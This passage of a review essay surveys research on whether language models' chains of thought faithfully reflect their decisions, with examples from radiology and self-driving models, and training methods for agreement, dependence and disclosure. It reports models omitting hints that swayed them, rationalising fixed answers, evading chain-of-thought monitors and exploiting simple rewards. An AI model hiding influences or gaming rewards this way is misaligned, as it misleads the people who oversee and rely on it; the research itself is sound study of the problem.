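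One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It did this in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared.

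Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

These figures are compatible with Chen and colleagues' much worse results for the last two models. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, most of which gave the model little reason to err.

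Another possible, more innocent explanation is that changing the order of the names leads a model to recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning inside the model before it began to reason, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. In some of its cases, the model gives no false reason but leaves out an important part of the decision.

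### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. A model may use the steps it writes without mentioning the hint that led it to write them.

They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose texts failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then measured how much of the hint's influence passed through these texts. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and *p* the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The direct effect changes the question but keeps the text, while the indirect effect changes the text but keeps the question:

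direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. So a text that never mentioned the professor still moved the model towards the professor's answer, even after the researchers removed the hint from the question.

This is good evidence that the text drives the answer, in the sense used earlier, but it doesn't show that the individual steps do. A text written under the influence of a hint usually argues for the hinted option and may state it, so feeding the text back to the model is much like editing the stated manoeuvre of a driving model.

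Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor hint rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the first model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But this chance can only rise with more samples, and a model that mentioned the hint at random in just 13% of its texts would also reach about 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Their better evidence is that the chance barely rose with two other kinds of hint, which suggests that the models left those out for a different reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, because both answers and explanations can vary between runs, though a doctor normally sees only one explanation.

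The two sides are largely measuring different things. Hint tests check whether the text describes the decision, and Zaman and Srivastava's test checks whether the text influences it. For example, the word "cough" on a referral might lead a radiology model to describe a doubtful shadow as an opacity, and the model might then diagnose pneumonia from its own description. Deleting the opacity would change the diagnosis, so the model does use the written step. But the doctor wouldn't learn that the model might have called the same shadow normal without the referral. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is dangerous. That seems right for someone who has to find such a bias, but it is no reason to assume that the written steps have no effect on the decision.

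### Explanations that help predict the model

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model then predicts the answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

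(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, scores 0.2.

All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote explanations that helped the predictors. The scores ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The models therefore passed a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test for people.

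The explanations still achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predictors. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Their results therefore support the claim that explanations partly describe the model's criteria, but not the claim that the model needs the explanation to reach its decision.

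### When the answer has to pass through the text

Many questions in hint tests are easy enough for a model to answer without written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that this explains the failures. When a model can work out an answer internally, its written reasoning can be a rationalization. A task too long to work out internally requires the model to write down intermediate results and use them, which makes the written reasoning much harder to bypass.

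*G*, the gain from reading the written steps, is large for a long calculation and probably close to zero for a judgement that a model can make in one pass.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such a difference between easy and hard questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer while the model was still writing. They compared the probe with another language model that was given only the text written so far. On MMLU, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer long before it could be predicted from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, the two methods' predictions of DeepSeek-R1's answer improved at about the same rate. The average gap between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

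The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B (0.435 and 0.227), so some of its reasoning on hard questions was also written after it had already reached an answer. Among the DeepSeek models, larger ones tended to reach their MMLU answers earlier. A larger model may therefore not need to write out its steps on a task where today's model does.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift in the model's belief. In these models, "wait" can reflect real uncertainty, whereas Luo and colleagues' radiology texts included it for style.

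In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer before the model had written anything. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988. For logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped more, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points in accuracy from reasoning about logic problems, but less than one from reasoning about anachronisms.

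Cox and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to favour the opposite answer. The models often switched and sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is a clear example of how a model can produce a justification for a fixed conclusion. But the researchers continued altering the activity while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's original answer was fixed before it began writing.

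Human judgements also partly fit the division. Experts in Shen and colleagues' study labelled a higher share of chains of thought unfaithful on factual and biology questions than on logic and mathematics questions.

### Where the division by task breaks down

A model may rely on text it doesn't need. Lanham and colleagues found little relation between how much reasoning improved accuracy and how much it affected the answers. On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed the answers more than on any other task except algebra. Cox and colleagues' models rarely needed their text to spot anachronisms, but when given mistaken reasoning instead, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Alpamayo-1.5 likewise responded to false sentences although it hardly needed the ones it wrote. A model may be able to make a diagnosis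 from an image alone, but a false sentence in the report can still change that diagnosis.

Text can also improve answers without being informative, as the swapped search logs did for the maze models. (Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit when they replaced a language model's reasoning with rows of dots, so this may depend on training.)

The most direct challenge comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one of their tasks, a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They counted the reasoning as necessary only where the model, when it had to answer at once, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. They then removed one fact and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought. If *p*₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the share without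 it, the fact must have influenced at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers. If removing the patient's sex lowers the share from 50% to 40%, for example, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

For Qwen3-8B, the average *R* was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine". The model almost never cited either as a reason in its written reasoning, though it often repeated the patient's details at the start.

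Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model did the difficult part in writing, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and then silently took the patient's sex into account at the end. They withheld the fact while the model reasoned and inserted it only once the answer had settled. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come earlier, by changing what the model wrote. As with the professor's hint, the fact affected the written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

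Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to show in a model's written reasoning when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that influence specifically. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and they tested only models with up to 31 billion parameters. If they are right, a model that has to calculate a nodule's growth may have to write out the calculation, but it could still measure nodules as larger in older patients without mentioning age.

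Hard questions also bring their own kinds of unfaithfulness. In Shen and colleagues' study, experts labelled 18% of the chains of thought for easy logic questions unfaithful, and 38% of those for hard ones. Arcuschin and colleagues found models reaching correct answers to difficult mathematics problems through steps that the same models called illogical when asked separately. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed Shen and colleagues' released data and found that 69% of the unfaithful texts ended in a wrong answer. The counts in Shen and colleagues' own paper give 52%, so the exact share is uncertain. When a task is too long for one pass and also too hard for the model to solve in writing, the model still has to produce an answer, and its text may hide the fact that it hasn't solved the task.

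Angdembay and colleagues also found a problem with a common intervention test, which removes steps and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the probability less when experts considered the text faithful (0.230) than when they considered it a rationalization (0.405). A model that has solved a problem may work out the missing step again. The experts may also have been wrong, since they saw only the text. Either way, this is another reason not to treat a small change after an edit as proof that a model ignored its text.

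### From general models to models trained on records

Developers in medicine and driving seem especially likely to treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought to reflect the model's actual computation. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35) and 38% among papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37).

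The tests of general models give these developers good reason to be cautious. The argument from necessity also suggests that written reasoning in much of radiology and driving is at risk of being unfaithful, because a model can often do the task without it, as CheXagent-3B and Song and colleagues' driving model did. But a model may need more than a single pass for a task that a radiologist can do at a glance. Developers can check this for each type of case by making the model answer immediately, as Bürger and colleagues did.

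The tests don't show that training on human records causes the problem, because most of the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning or from text that other models had written. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce the problem without any records. According to Young, models that learned to exploit hints for reward in Chen and colleagues' training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

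Of the models in these studies, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to pure imitation, because it was trained only to continue existing text. Arcuschin and colleagues found that 3.25% of its question pairs were unfaithful, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a related model that was also trained as an assistant. The difference is small, the two models are different versions, and general web text is a poor substitute for a hospital's archive.

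Training on records could still make omissions worse. Radiologists seldom write that the referral suggested the diagnosis, so fine-tuning on their reports penalizes a model for mentioning it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not penalize this. A model trained on reports would therefore probably mention a referral's influence less often than a copy rewarded only for correct answers, but none of these studies made that comparison.

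## Attempts to recover missing reasoning or tie it to the answer

If an archive contains diagnoses but little of the reasoning behind them, a developer can have a model work backwards from each diagnosis to write the missing steps. The developer can also change the training so that the model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes, or so that it reports what influenced them. Researchers have tried both, though most work on reconstructing steps has used mathematics problems and general questions.

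### Working backwards from the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early and influential recipe for reconstructing steps. They start with a language model, about ten worked examples, and thousands of questions that have answers but no reasoning. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. If the answer is correct, the researchers keep the rationale.
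3. If it is wrong, they ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, then return to step 1 with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. They delete the marked answer before training, so the model learns to write the rationale as if it had not been given the answer. Fan and colleagues' mined radiology texts were produced similarly, in that GPT-4o had the diagnosis before it planned the steps.

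The base model was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. On common-sense questions with five options, it scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop but without step 3, and 72.5% with step 3. On school mathematics, step 3 raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. However, step 3 supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the mathematics questions, compared with 8.5% of the common-sense ones, so the mathematics result is a weak test of that step.

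The weak point is the filter, because a correct answer is evidence of good reasoning only if bad reasoning would usually have led to a wrong one. That holds for adding long numbers, where a slip in the working nearly always makes the sum wrong, but it holds less well for multiple choice. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 12 bad rationales pass the filter for every 40 good ones, and 23% of the training set is bad. With two options, the share is 43%. Questions such as "is there pneumonia?" and "should the car brake?" are yes-or-no decisions, which Zelikman and colleagues themselves warn produce many poor rationales.

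Step 3 has an even weaker filter because the prompt already contains the answer. This step also applies only to questions the model got wrong, and in radiology some of those can't be answered from the original input. If the radiologist relied on an earlier scan that the model can't see, the model will fail in step 1 and then invent a justification in step 3.

### Guessing the thoughts behind a text

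Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, start from the idea that a written text is the compressed result of a longer thought process. They call the text *X* and the thoughts *Z*, and train a model on both together:

*p*(*Z*, *X*) = *p*(*Z*) · *p*(*X* | *Z*).

Nobody wrote down the thoughts *Z* behind a text *X*, so a generator, *q*(*Z* | *X*), has to propose them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was given a passage from a web page about mathematics and the text before it, and wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the passage left unsaid. The researchers then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and the proposed thoughts. They randomly put the thoughts either before the passage, which teaches the model to think first, or after it, which teaches the model to reconstruct thoughts from a text.

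On a standard set of competition problems, the model scored 5.7% after training on the raw pages, 19.4% after training on paraphrases in the style of a chain of thought, and 25.4% after training on the reconstructed thoughts. Most of the gain therefore came from spelling out the mathematics in some form.

Some of it may also have come from knowledge that GPT-4o-mini added. To do without a stronger teacher, Ruan and colleagues had the small model propose several candidate thoughts for each passage and favoured the better ones. The usual weight for this purpose is

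*w* = *p*(*Z*) · *p*(*X* | *Z*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*).

The factor *p*(*X* | *Z*) favours thoughts that make the passage more probable. On its own, it would favour a "thought" that copies the passage, because the copy makes the passage almost certain. The factor *p*(*Z*) prevents this because the copy is as improbable beforehand as the passage. STaR's step 3 has no such safeguard. After an initial round of supervision, the small model kept improving for at least three rounds of proposing thoughts and training on them.

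None of this shows that the writer had these thoughts. Many kinds of reasoning can lead to the same record, as the earlier formula for hidden reasoning implies, and the weights favour thoughts to which the model assigns high probability. For a radiology report, these would probably be the textbook steps to the diagnosis, even if the radiologist had recognised it at a glance.

### How a known answer shapes the steps

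Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a model's reasoning changes when the model can see the answer. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the given answer and *R* the reasoning the model writes to connect them. They use three measures of what they call anchoring.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question.

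Trajectory anchoring is the average, over all tokens in the reasoning, of

*H*(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far),

where *H* is the model's uncertainty about what comes next. If seeing the answer makes each next word much easier to predict, the answer is steering the text.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much of the answer a reader could recover from the reasoning:

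(*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − *ℓ*(*A* | *Q*)) / −*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*),

where *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It is 0 if the reasoning leaves the answer as surprising as before and 1 if it makes the answer certain. A sound proof would also score high on this measure, so a high score alone doesn't indicate rationalization. For this reason Peng and colleagues scaled their results against reference texts, including reasoning from a model that never saw the answer.

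They compared four ways of asking for the reasoning. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Instructions to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Same, but do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

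Telling the model to hide the answer made the text look slightly more independent but increased trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it, but this is only an analogy, as they did not look inside the model to check it. The result is a warning for developers who show a model the outcome and ask it to reason as if it didn't know. NVIDIA did something similar when it gave GPT-5 whole driving clips and told it to take its evidence from the first two seconds.

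The outline worked better. The model first lists the steps by function, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and describes each without its result ("calculate the ratio", but not the number). It then writes the full reasoning from this list. The three scores fell by 28%, 30% and 22%. But the model still sees the answer at both stages, and one of the permitted functions is "backtrack". It can therefore plan a change of mind before writing the reasoning, which is similar to the "hmm" and "wait" in Luo and colleagues' radiology texts.

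Peng and colleagues then trained models on 100,000 reconstructed chains of thought. On open-ended user requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 with the plain instructions, 56.3 with outlines, and 59.5 when the outlines came from a teacher trained to write them. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the same model scored 70.0% before this training. Its score fell to 33.3% with the plain instructions and to 44.2% with the best outlines, so the outlines recovered about 30% of the loss.

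Peng and colleagues call the effect of the mismatch "catastrophic" on such tasks. Some of the loss must have another cause, because they also say that the training questions contained little mathematics this difficult, and training on unrelated material can erode a skill. Training the model on ordinary forward reasoning about the same questions and then testing it on the AIME would separate the two causes. They compared forward and backward reasoning only on open-ended requests, where choosing the best of three forward attempts scored 46.7, plain reconstruction 44.0, outlines 48.2, and outlines from the trained teacher 55.1.

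### When a reconstruction is good enough

A reconstructed chain of thought can be worth training on even though no one actually reasoned that way, as long as a model could have written it without knowing the answer. To reconstruct the reasoning behind a diagnosis of an enlarged heart, for example, software would measure the heart and chest on the X-ray before a model writes up the ratio. A ratio guessed from the diagnosis would lead to the same final answer, so a developer has to check the measurements against the image as well as checking the answer.

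There is no good reconstruction of the reasoning behind some decisions, such as whether to stop at an amber light when only half of drivers do. A developer could detect such cases by also asking for a justification of the opposite decision. If the two justifications are equally convincing, an honest developer would write in the training text that either choice was reasonable.

Even a good reconstruction may do nothing to make the trained model use its own steps. That takes a different kind of training.

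### Agreement, dependence and disclosure

Training can aim at several relations between a model's text and its decision, and papers often call all of them consistency or faithfulness:

- **Agreement:** the model does what its text states.
- **Causal dependence:** changing the text would change the decision.
- **Disclosure:** the text mentions everything that influenced the decision.

Suppose a self-driving car generates the text "slowing down for the red light" and slows down, but would have slowed anyway because of a pedestrian the text doesn't mention. The text matches the action, but it didn't cause the car to slow and it omits the main influence. Models can't disclose every influence on their actions, so researchers train them to disclose particular ones.

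### Rewarding a path that matches the text

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* uses reinforcement learning to improve agreement between the written reasoning and the planned path. Software translates the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The output gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't recognise an intention in the text. Separately, a large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled explanation for that scene.

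NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model.

| Training | Text matches path | Grade for reasoning | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

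The second row is the most informative. Rewarding better explanations improved the model's explanations, but its driving matched them less often than before. A developer who looked only at the explanations' grades would have thought the model was becoming more transparent.

The reward for agreement fixed this, and it may also have created some dependence. During training the model writes several outputs for each scene. If one states "nudge left" and another "keep lane", each path earns the reward only by matching its own text, so it pays for the path to follow the text. If all the outputs state the same decision, though, the model can earn full reward by working out text and path separately from the images. The paper doesn't report what happens when someone edits the text. (Manalu and colleagues' low match rate for Alpamayo-R1 doesn't measure this reward, because the version they tested had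 not been through reinforcement learning.)

The larger loophole is that the stated reason can be false. A car that writes "nudge left because of the truck" gets the full reward for agreement if it nudges left, even if it did so because of a cyclist. The grade for reasoning doesn't fix this, because it compares the stated cause with a label that a person or model wrote to explain what a human driver did.

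### Making the path obey the decision

Zhang and colleagues aim directly at making the answer depend on the reasoning. Their model, Commit2Drive, states a "commitment", which is one of four decisions about speed (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule assigns one of the same four decisions to any path, so the stated decision can be compared directly with the planned path. A path counts as "stop" if it ends below 0.5 m/s, as "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as "keep".

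The commitment reaches the planner through a small lookup table with one entry per decision. Nothing else from the language model's internal state passes through the table, so the planner can't pick up a hidden decision that differs from the written one. But the planner also receives separate information about the scene and could produce a path from that alone. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues train it on several paths for each scene, one for every decision that would be safe and legal there. Only the commitment distinguishes these paths, so the planner has to use it.

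On ten test routes, the planned path contradicted the stated decision on 1.8% of frames. In a separate comparison, removing the lookup table raised this rate from 2% to 15%. As reported earlier, forcing a different decision changed the path to match almost every time, so the path depends on the decision rather than just agreeing with it.

The model learns the constraint from examples and nothing enforces it on the road, so it isn't guaranteed to hold. It covers speed but not steering, and it applies to the plan rather than to what the car then does. The car keeps replanning over the following seconds, and its actual motion contradicted the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. Another model, SimLingo, had a much larger mismatch between decision and plan (49.3%) but a smaller one between decision and actual motion (21.0%). By the latter measure, SimLingo's stated decisions were a better guide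 to how the car would move.

Tying a path to a text can also make driving worse if the text is the less reliable of the two. When the stated decision and the path conflicted in MindDrive, the model that Commit2Drive builds on, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases on recorded drives and the path in 13%, so forcing that model's path to match its text would have been a bad idea. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in Commit2Drive by retraining the decisions too. Commit2Drive's driving score was 78.50, slightly above MindDrive's published 78.04.

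The reasons only rule out some decisions. The model receives them before deciding, as short statements from its own perception system. A red light within reach, for example, excludes "keep" and "accelerate". A reader can see which decisions were unavailable, but not why the model chose the one it did from the rest.

### Checking the steps against the X-ray

In radiology, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, reward steps that are correct about the image. Their model goes through the chest region by region. For each region it gives a name, the coordinates of a box around it, and a finding, and then it writes the report. The spatial reward is the overlap between the model's box and the reference box, divided by the area they cover together (abbreviated IoU). The factual reward measures how well the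 finding matches the radiologist's description of that region. The total is

*R* = *R*_spatial + 1[IoU > 0.25] · *R*_factual,

where the bracket is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.25 and 0 otherwise. A correct finding in the wrong place therefore earns nothing.

The condition matters because the model exploited simpler rewards. It drew good boxes but wrote the same finding in each when trained with the spatial reward alone, and it attached correct findings to the wrong regions when trained with the factual reward alone. In a smaller training run, these two versions scored 20.7 and 20.3 on RadGraph-F1, which measures report accuracy by comparing clinical findings. A version with neither reward scored slightly higher, at 21.2, and the combination scored 23.7.

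In the full experiment, rewarding only the final report gave a RadGraph-F1 of 21.0, rewarding only the steps gave 23.2, and rewarding both gave 27.9. These results are better evidence for checking the steps than ChestX-Reasoner's gain of 0.013, because the score here measures only the finished report.

But neither reward compares the steps with the report that follows them. Both texts should resemble what the radiologist wrote, so they will tend to agree, much as a driving model's text and path agree when both come from the same images. Musinguzi and colleagues point out that the model combines separate effusions on the left and right into "bilateral pleural effusions", and take this as a sign that it reasons over the regions. The model could equally have learned the phrase from reports, where it is common. Deleting one effusion from the steps and seeing whether "bilateral" disappears from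 the report would distinguish between these explanations, but they don't report such a test. The steps do give a doctor a list of claims with locations, each of which the doctor can check against the image.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, try to make a model's reasoning disclose what influenced its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have the model answer with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning written with the hint present and predicts the first model's answer without the hint. If the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't reveal this, the simulator will usually be wrong.

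When that happens, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence openly, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful texts more probable and the misleading ones less probable. It also discourages the model from attributing its answer to a hint it didn't use, since that misleads the simulator too.

The rewritten texts are themselves after-the-fact accounts, produced with knowledge of what the model answered in the other condition. Here the hindsight helps because the researchers measured the influence before the model wrote about it. Rewriting was also five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

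With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, detection of hints improved by about 35 points on a score that combines the share of influenced answers detected with the share of false alarms avoided. Predictions improved by only 2 points on more general variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The model learned to admit hints in favor of an option, but the improvement did not carry over to hints against one, so it seems to have learned something narrower than openness about its reasons. It may also still defer to the professor as much as before. Hase and Potts accept this because they train the model to report its influences, not to choose better ones.

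Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use an even simpler reward. They insert a word into a question. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says this was to be helpful. With "secretly" added, it might say that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions a word that changed its decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise, so mentioning every word is no better than mentioning none.

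For inserted words, the correlation between *I* and *M* over a whole dataset rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it reports the same figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error. Training on inserted words carried over only weakly to hints, with a correlation of 0.18 for Llama and no clear effect for Qwen.

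In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but they still left the word out of their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the influential words before training and never updated the list. The model's decisions may have shifted during training, so some of the gain could come from decisions moving towards the old list. More fundamentally, the model writes its explanation after deciding, so the decision can't depend on the explanation.

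Ordinary fine-tuning can also teach disclosure if the target texts name a real influence. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word *w* of a text *x* in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own prediction *ŷ* fell:

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

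They then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect on its prediction. For a 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of tweets, the share of named words whose removal changed the prediction rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Even the training targets passed this test only 30.4% of the time, because often no single word determines the prediction. Models trained this way also became better at rewriting a text to reverse their own prediction.

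Unlike radiology reports and driving narrations, the targets in this experiment describe what influenced the model being trained, so every model needs its own set. A one-word explanation of a tweet is also much shorter than a page of findings.

### What each method trains

The table shows how far each method pursues the three aims.

| Method | Agreement | Causal dependence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
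| Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward | Main aim | Possible side effect | No |
| Commit2Drive's commitments | Yes | Main aim, from decision to path | No |
| Spatial and factual rewards for X-rays | Only because steps and report share a reference | Unknown | No |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | No | Unknown | Main aim, for chosen changes to the input |
| Reward for mentioning influential words | No | None, since the explanation comes last | Main aim, for inserted words and hints |
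| Training on the most influential word | No | None, since the explanation comes last | Main aim, for one word |

A developer could try to combine these methods, for example by making a car's path match its stated decision and training the model to disclose what influenced that decision. Fine-tuning on records afterwards could undo the disclosure training, because it penalizes the model for mentioning influences that the writers left out.
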